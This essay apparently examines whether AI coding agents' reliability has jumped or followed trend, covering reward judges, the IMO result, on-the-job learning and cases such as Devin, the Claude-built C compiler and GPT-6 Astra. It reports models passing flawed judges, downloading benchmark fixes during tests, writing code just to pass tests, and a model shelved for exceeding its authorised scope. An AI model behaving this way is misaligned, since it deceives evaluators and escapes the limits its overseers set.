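OpenAI's own tests show one reason reliability lagged. The company trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. With the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, about the level of the median contestant. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could already write much better programs than the ones behind its official score, but it couldn't tell which of its attempts were good.

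### Scoring answers that are hard to check

A better way of choosing among answers can raise results without changing the model that produces them. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a trained scoring program to choose among them, the figure rose to 93%.

A good judge matters even more in training. A program can compare a number with the correct number, but it can't easily judge a written proof, a software design or the readability of code. Developers can use a second model as the judge, but on hard tasks even a low error rate can mean that most of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model being trained makes 1,000 attempts and 10 are right, a judge that accepts all 10 plus 5% of the wrong ones rewards about 60 attempts, 50 of them wrong. Training then mostly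 teaches the model to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only 0.5% of the wrong attempts, about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are right.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced a result that suggested it had made progress on this problem. The Decoder reports that an unreleased model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The model had the same time limits as human contestants, used no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs.

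People were most excited by OpenAI's claim that it had built a general reasoning model, instead of training one specifically for the IMO, and had new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the techniques as general and extending far beyond competition mathematics. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, compared IMO problems with those in earlier tests by how long they take top humans. A school word problem takes about six seconds, a problem on the qualifying exam about ten minutes and an IMO problem about 100 minutes.

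If the techniques were as general as OpenAI claimed, they could have improved coding agents where they are weakest. Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, because the code is badly written or ignores the project's conventions. A program that could recognise these faults could be used to train agents to avoid them.

OpenAI's result was also open to doubt because the company had arranged the grading itself and had an obvious interest in making the result sound important. Google DeepMind also scored 35 points, and the competition's own coordinators graded its answers. Greenblatt thought Google had probably reached that score without OpenAI's advance. If so, the whole field was already close to a gold-medal score, and the new techniques mattered less than they seemed to.

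Greenblatt estimated that the advance was worth less than a quarter of a year of progress for coding agents, partly because of how those agents learn. He was thinking mainly of tasks with automatic tests, where a better marker adds little because the tests already check the work. He expected the advance to help with clean, readable code, but doubted that a technique for checking proofs would be much use for checking software.

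One reader answered that a similar approach had already worked outside mathematics. Researchers had used RL to train a model to write chapters of fiction, and evaluators preferred its chapters to the original model's 64.7% of the time. Another reader pointed out that this shows only that developers can apply the approach to fiction, not that a model trained on proofs gets better at anything else, and that a preference of about two to one is not overwhelming.

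The ECI shows no jump in the following year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score in Epoch AI's data rose from 150.0 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the existing trend. The largest step was 3.2 points, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks after the previous leader, and it put the best score only about a month ahead of the trend. Outsiders can't tell which of these models used the new techniques. Most of the tests in the index are also scored automatically, so it could miss an improvement in judgement or style.

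Evidence on work that is harder to check is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than models from a year earlier at designing evaluations for METR, but it scored under 50% on FrontierCode 2.0. Neither test isolates the effect of better marking from other changes over the same period. Greenblatt's low estimate therefore remains plausible, and no public evidence suggests a gain of a year or more.

The IMO model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which may have been more interesting than the answers it did give. Scientific American, which interviewed Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu, presents this as a major step towards solving "hallucination", the tendency of models to state false things confidently. For someone who relies on a coding agent, an admission of failure does far less harm than a plausible wrong patch. But by mid-2026 this behaviour had not clearly spread to products. In the Princeton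 tests, some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors at showing less confidence when they were wrong.

### Learning on the job

Current models stop learning when training ends, because using a model doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. During a job, the agent can refer to whatever text fits in its context window, the limited amount that the model can read at once. After the job, the agent loses that text unless the scaffold saves it. An agent that spends all afternoon working out why a company's build system fails may have to work it out again the next day.

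Critics compare such an agent to an employee who is always on the first day of the job, however good the previous employee's notes are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers compensate by training models in particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. Patel thinks either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this preparation pointless, or they won't, in which case artificial general intelligence is not imminent.

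Another argument is that models may not learn to adapt over several days if they never have to do so in training. They practise on millions of puzzles, bug fixes and other short jobs, then have to work for days on something unfamiliar. People, by contrast, often fail at a step, repeat it and soon get it right nearly every time.

The three main ways to give an agent a memory are to enlarge its context window, let it write notes that it reads at the start of later jobs, or update the model's weights with what it learns. Notes take little compute, and a person can read and correct them, but the agent has to record the right things and find them again when they matter. Updating the weights could make a lesson part of how the model works, as practice does for people, but it could also damage existing skills or make a wrong lesson permanent.

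Companies started by giving models access to notes and records of past work. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and in September Anthropic gave developers a tool that lets Claude store information in files between sessions. There was also a rumour in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, was working on models that continue to train while in use. Recalling a user's preferences is useful but falls far short of becoming expert in a codebase.

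The main reliability tests can't detect an agent that learns from earlier jobs, because METR and the Princeton team repeat each task but start every run afresh. A better test would give an agent fifty jobs in one codebase and compare its results on the last ten with those of an identical agent whose memory the testers erase after each job. Without the second agent, the testers could conclude that the first had learned when the last ten jobs were simply easier.

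A programmer who knows a codebase can work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR uses to time its tasks. If agents gained as much from experience, they might handle familiar tasks ten times as long as they can now. That is a little over three doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the current rate. Companies that use the agents would see a break from the trend, but METR's chart would not show it because its tasks are always new to the agent.

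That is close to an upper limit, since not every job depends on local knowledge and agents already read unfamiliar code much faster than people do. The benefit would also depend on why agents fail. In METR's data, an agent's runs at a given task usually all succeed or all fail. An agent that fails because it doesn't know a project's unwritten rules could learn them from one correction, but experience won't help much if the work is too hard for it.

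Learning while they work could also make agents harder to trust. Two copies of the same model would come to behave differently as they worked for different teams, so one team's good results would be weaker evidence that another team would get good results. Even within a team, an agent that passed eighty checks in a row might change before the next eighty. Developers would have to show that an agent still behaves well after it has learned something new.

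Even without lasting learning, agents have reached a 50% horizon of about a working week, so they evidently don't need it for long pieces of work when the task is well specified. The lack of it probably matters more in a job that lasts for months, where much of what a programmer needs to know is not written down.

### Poor first versions

New methods usually start out promising in theory and bad in practice. Researchers improve prototypes, and companies adopt a method once it is about as good as what they already have, so customers see little change when companies switch. Q* fits this pattern, since it could do only school mathematics in 2023. Anyone who expects a jump from learning on the job therefore has to explain why its first version would be good.

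The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is the usual counterexample. Google researchers published it in 2017, and it replaced earlier designs within a few years. But other researchers had already introduced its central component, a way for a network to weigh the relevance of each part of a text to every other part, so it was less of a break than it looks. By one estimate, the transformer accounts for about 23% of the improvement in algorithms since its publication, which is a very large share for one idea but leaves most of the progress to others.

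A stronger objection is that a poor first version could be added to a very capable model. Today's models already know far more than any person and work much faster. If they lack only one ingredient, even a crude form of it might suddenly make them much more capable. This argument comes from a debate about superintelligence, and its author imagined the change taking hours or days. A milder version is plausible for coding agents, because even a clumsy way of learning a codebase could help an agent a lot if it already writes good code.

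In reply, a forum contributor writing after the release of o1 estimated a roughly 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough, made over the course of a month, leads to very powerful AI from a starting point well below it. The contributor also gave about a 40% chance that very powerful AI emerges while a new approach, invented within the previous year, is making progress substantially faster, possibly for a short time, but was quite uncertain about this second figure. The contributor considered reasoning models an example of gradual change, since OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023.

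Both figures describe how very powerful AI might arrive. They are one person's judgement, not the result of a calculation. They have no date attached, so they don't give the chance of a breakthrough in any particular year, and they are not specifically about the reliability of coding agents. The contributor thought a burst of faster progress was about four times as likely as a single decisive month, and the reasoning models looked much more like the burst. From the first reports of Q*, a company had ten months before it could use o1-preview and seventeen before it could use o3. To make use of that time, it would have had to take an unverified story about school mathematics very seriously.

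## How have announcements of breakthrough coding systems fared?

None of the best-known announcements since 2024 proved to be a general jump in reliability, though several described real progress. The results usually held for the demonstrated task, or for one way of running the test, but looked weaker when other people tried something slightly different. Sceptics also made mistakes, mostly by treating the faults of a first version as permanent.

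### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

Cognition announced its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions and had done real jobs on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. The main evidence was a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, where the previous best was 1.96%.

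Most of this sevenfold gain came from a change in how the model worked. In earlier entries, a model received the bug report and some of the project's files and had to write a patch in one attempt. Devin could search the project, run the code and try again for up to 45 minutes. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) acknowledged that the two sets of scores weren't strictly comparable. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted that the comparison also left out the newest models, Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

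Two months later, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, got almost the same result as Devin with an open-source scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the benchmark with the scaffold, up from 1.3% when it had to answer in one go. It is unclear which system was better, because Cognition had tested Devin on 570 of the 2,294 problems, and Devin's true score could be anywhere from about 11% to 17%.

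Yang and colleagues also used 300 simpler problems to measure where the gain came from. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 2.7% to 11% when it could use an ordinary command line, and to 18% when it had search and editing commands designed for language models, including a check that rejected edits with syntax errors.

Claude 3 Opus, which came out the same month as Devin, scored 3.8% in one go. The best score for that method had roughly doubled in five months, and at that rate it would have taken about ten more months to reach Devin's level. This estimate is very unreliable because it rests on only two scores. Letting a model act and see the results was still a real advance, and Cognition was early to show it working on real projects.

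Outsiders were less impressed with Devin as an engineer. ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* reports that the developer Carl Brown repeated the Upwork job from Cognition's video. It took him 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed. The research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks over a month, and *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) counts 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes a trial at another AI company, Liquid AI, which spent $212 on ten tasks and found that Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest.

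That makes 4 full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. Devin's benchmark score was surprisingly close to its success rate on ordinary work, perhaps by luck. But Cognition overstated how useful an agent with that score would be.

Devin's failures wasted a lot of time because nobody could tell in advance which tasks would go wrong. When Answer.AI asked for a setup that Answer.AI's hosting service didn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that the service didn't have. In another task, a tester spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

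### Devin's later record

By April 2025, the tester at Liquid AI had a better opinion of Devin. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using it to having three to five interns per engineer and calls the $500 monthly price a good investment, although Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex.

Later figures cover pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) gives the share that customers merged, and the analytics site Amplifying has counted merges on public projects since then.

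| Period | Devin's pull requests merged | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34% | Cognition |
| 2025 | 67% | Cognition |
| Late June to mid-August 2026 | 60.3% | Amplifying |
| Late August to mid-October 2026 | 70.4% | Amplifying |

The share of Devin's pull requests that people didn't merge halved in a year and then changed little. On tasks of fixed difficulty, growth in time horizons would imply that failures halve about every four months. But people presumably gave Devin harder work as it improved, and the public projects may differ from those of Cognition's customers.

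Merging is also weak evidence of quality. Amplifying found that in the summer of 2026, 95% of Devin's merged pull requests had no review recorded on GitHub, which hosts the projects. Someone may have reviewed some of those changes carefully without leaving a record, but many probably got no careful review.

### Faulty tests

Cognition noticed in 2024 that some SWE-bench problems were unfair. In one, the hidden test accepted only an exact error message, so an agent couldn't pass without already knowing the wording.

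OpenAI later found that such faults were common. It audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate across the whole benchmark is lower. Even if all the other problems were sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also estimated that 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken.

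Faults like these can hide the kind of improvement that matters for reliability. The table shows the failure rate a benchmark would report if its flawed tests rejected every solution.

| Agent's failure rate on sound problems | Reported rate if 16% of tests are flawed | Reported rate if 30% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 44% |
| 5% | 20% | 34% |
| 1% | 17% | 31% |

An agent that used to fail one sound problem in twenty and now fails one in a hundred is five times as reliable, but its benchmark score has risen by only about three percentage points, so someone following the benchmark would think progress had stalled.

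Other faults in SWE-bench exaggerate progress. The fixes for its problems are public, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of them in training. Agents can also look up a fix during the test. Cognition guarded against this by deleting later versions of each project and reading Devin's successful runs.

By 2026 such precautions were harder to get right. In July, Scale Labs changed the data in *SWE Atlas*, which includes a test-writing benchmark built on projects from SWE-bench Pro, because models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to download the original fixes. The same update raised the limit for newer models from 250 steps to 500, so a newer model could beat an older one partly because it was allowed more steps.

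### GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Many people expected a jump like the one they remembered from GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, 2.9 points more than o3 had scored a little under four months earlier. At the trend rate since late 2024, the gain would have been about 4.3 points, so GPT-5 was roughly a month behind the trend. METR's time horizon for the model was also close to what Greenblatt had forecast from steady progress.

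The name GPT-5 probably made the disappointment worse. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, which is about three years of progress at the pre-2024 pace, but 21 of those points had already come with o1 and o3. Customers who had been using o3 would therefore have seen an ordinary update, rather than the huge improvement seen by someone switching straight from GPT-4. Companies decide which releases get a new number, so a new number is poor evidence of a jump in capability.

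### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In early 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini of Anthropic, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Carlini reported that the compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

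Each agent ran in an endless loop. It claimed a task by writing a small file visible to the others, did the work, merged it and started afresh, with only the project's files as a record of earlier work. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because every agent could take a different one. But when the agents moved on to Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

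Carlini used GCC, the standard free compiler, to help the agents make progress again. He compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a few random ones with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't work, the agents' compiler had to have mishandled some of those few files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different group.

No one had to check the agents' code as they wrote it. But the agents relied on an expert who put most of his effort into their tests and environment, and on an existing compiler that supplied the right answers, and few software projects have either.

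Carlini disclosed that the compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that his demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. He tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations, but new features and fixes often broke what already worked.

Outsiders found that much of the claim was true. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an attempt to build Linux for ordinary PCs. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking then produced 40,784 errors and the build failed. Carlini's use of GCC's linker may explain why he got further.

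The same tester built the database program SQLite with both compilers. Both versions gave correct answers, but a set of queries took 10 seconds with GCC's unoptimised version and over two hours with the agents' version, 737 times as long. One query took about 98% of the two hours. Without it, the agents' version would have been roughly ten times slower than GCC's.

*CCC vs GCC* attributes that query's 158,000-fold slowdown to small delays that compound over a billion steps. This can't be right, because if every step takes ten times as long, the whole query takes ten times as long, however many steps it has. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is far too fast for a billion steps. The two versions were probably searching the data in different ways, which suggests that CCC had made an error that affected the speed but not the answer.

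John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that generate random C programs to test compilers, looked for errors that do change the answer. In an early test by someone else, the agents' compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026) cut each failing program he found down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its only other guidance was two good compilers to compare against. After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, testing with about 200,000 new programs from each tool found no more.

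With no failures in 200,000 tests, the true failure rate on programs of this kind is very likely below one in 60,000. It had been about one in seven with the first tool, so 11 repairs made the compiler several thousand times as reliable on this kind of input. This shows that a high failure rate can come from just a few mistakes. But finding them required a tool that could produce endless tests and recognise every wrong answer, and Regehr is sure that there are more bugs it can't find. He thinks the compiler isn't even a useful prototype by professional standards.

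Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, was kinder in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called the project real progress and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He saw nothing new in its design, which follows LLVM and GCC, and thought the code of both was clearly in Claude's training data. He also expected the compiler to do badly outside its own tests, because the agents had written parts of it just to pass them.

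Regehr's results are partial evidence against that prediction. A compiler that worked only on its own tests would have needed far more than 11 repairs to handle hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs.

There is no good trend to compare the compiler with, but Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but couldn't build any big program. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. That is fast progress, but earlier models could already do part of the project.

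Agents completed an even larger project in July 2026, when they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The port came to more than 535,000 lines and took 11 days, which is about seven times the daily output of the compiler project. As in MirrorCode, the agents had an original program to check their work against. Lattner had already said that AI is unusually well suited to rewriting and translating software. But the port's size and speed don't measure how often the new code fails, so they can't by themselves confirm a breakthrough in reliability.

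### Claude Mythos Preview

Some people called Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, a step change, while others thought it was close to trend. They were mostly looking at different measures. The model was not far off trend on the ECI, but its 80% horizon on METR's software tasks was nearly four times that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

METR could establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, an ordinary release in April would have reached about 17 hours. The estimate is the same whether one counts forward from Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, or back from GPT-6 Astra, which had about 40 hours in September. METR's result was therefore compatible with no jump.

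A model a year ahead of that trend would have had a horizon of about 136 hours, more than three times the horizon Astra had five months later. A lead that large seems very unlikely, even given how rough these estimates are. A lead of a few months is possible, and the 80% horizon is some evidence for it.

A lead like that could have several causes. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger. If the lead came only from training an unusually large model early, Anthropic's later models should have moved back towards the trend.

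Announced breakthroughs in coding systems don't seem to have brought a sudden jump in capability. Zvi gives Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 173.4 in November 2026, almost 11 points above Fable 5 in June. That is a rate of about 26 points a year, close to the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic. This is only one pair of scores, but it fits a steeper trend better than a single jump.

The gain in coding was much less clear. According to Zvi, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Fable 5.2 scored 67.6%, only 1.2 points more than Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, another programming benchmark, it scored 85.6%, below Opus 5.5's 91.2%. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for most work, so a record on a general index doesn't necessarily mean a better coding agent.

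### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results are genuine, but ARC Prize treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models.

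The best score had been 0.5% in March and about 30% in late July. Percentages tend to move slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between, so the ratio of the points a model gets to the points it misses is a better guide to progress. The best ratio roughly tripled each month from March to July, and Astra's 62.7% nearly kept to that pace, even though it looks like a leap in percentage terms. A score of 99.9% would mean the ratio had grown more than 2,000-fold in six weeks.

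The same model's score on the same day was therefore either on trend or far beyond it, depending on the software around the model. The trend is rough because it is based on so few scores, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

The choice of scaffold also changes which model is ahead. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard scaffold and Astra leads with the other kind, so both companies can say their model scored higher. Zvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard scaffold and 97.7% with the other kind. He gives Astra's score with the other kind as 98.6% instead of 99.9%.

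ARC-AGI-3 isn't a coding test. Astra was about a month ahead of trend on the ECI, and its time horizon was at most two or three months ahead.

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month after it failed the company's internal standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Success rates don't capture this kind of fault, and they may rise if a model finishes some tasks by exceeding that scope.

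GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also claimed that the new model beat Fable 5.2 on that test at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable 5.2's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. This may not have changed the result much.

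### What the sceptics missed

People who dismissed Devin in early 2025 were right about the version they had tried. Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI found little use for it, because he could do small tasks faster himself and expected it to fail at large ones. Less than two years later, people were merging 70% of its pull requests on public projects. Turing Post reports that the annualised revenue of Cognition, Devin's maker, passed $1 billion in September 2026. Some of that revenue presumably comes from other products, and customers sometimes pay for tools that disappoint them, but the total would be surprising if Devin were useless.

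Devin's benchmark score was also easy to dismiss, since the agent had failed six out of every seven problems. Within about two years, the best agents scored above 75% on SWE-bench problems. Flawed tests and memorised fixes make that figure unreliable, but they can't explain most of the rise. Answer.AI's conclusion was more careful than many reactions to it, because the team said only that it would stick with other tools for now.

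The C compiler had a similar reception. Within hours of its release, someone found that it couldn't compile the simple example in its own instructions on a new installation of Linux. More than 200 comments followed, including jokes that programmers' jobs were safe. The cause was trivial. The compiler wasn't looking in the right folders for some standard files, but it could translate every C file in the Linux build.

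Regehr handled his doubts better. He had half expected Codex's patches to turn the compiler into a mess, but he tried it and found the repairs impressive. Codex went badly wrong once, when he gave it a faulty test program, and he noticed and threw the work away. He thought the repairs seemed to work, but didn't claim to know whether they were good in any deeper sense.

### Counting the outcomes

The table classifies each case by how well its main claim held up. A claim is "narrow" if it held for one kind of task or one way of testing.

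| Case | What was claimed | What checks found | Distance from trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 2024 | An AI software engineer; 13.86% on SWE-bench | 4 full successes in 30 outside tasks | Perhaps ten months ahead on the benchmark | Overstated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Expert-level ability in any subject | An ordinary gain over o3 on the ECI | About a month behind | Overstated |
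| C compiler, early 2026 | Builds Linux; 100,000 lines for $20,000 | Translates real programs, but slow and with basic bugs | No earlier trend | Narrow |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A step change | A large gain on software tasks, little on the ECI | Near trend to about six months ahead | Narrow |
| Bun port, July 2026 | Over 535,000 lines in 11 days | Size and speed don't show reliability | No earlier trend | Unsettled |
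| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% with the standard scaffold | One to three months ahead | Narrow |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned for release in October | Failed OpenAI's internal standards | Unknown | Withdrawn |

No claim was confirmed as a general breakthrough. Three held up within a narrow scope, two were overstated, OpenAI withdrew one model, and the claim about the Bun port is unsettled. Some of these labels are debatable. Devin would belong in the narrow group if Cognition had claimed only the benchmark score, and Mythos Preview would look stronger to someone who cares only about software. OpenAI's "research intern" and its mathematics result would probably also belong in the narrow group.

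Six settled cases are also too few to show that such claims always fail. Even if 39% of such announcements were real breakthroughs, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in six.

Famous claims are also not a random sample. Suppose ten releases are all on trend, but the measurement of each one is typically off by two months of progress. The best-looking of the ten will seem about three months ahead on average. People will write about that one, and its lead will probably shrink when someone measures it again. Famous results should therefore disappoint somewhat even if every company is honest.

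Looking only at announced breakthroughs also misses some successes. One programmer remembered the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a big advance, but Anthropic didn't give it a new version number. It may miss some failures as well, since outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra only because journalists found out that OpenAI had shelved it.
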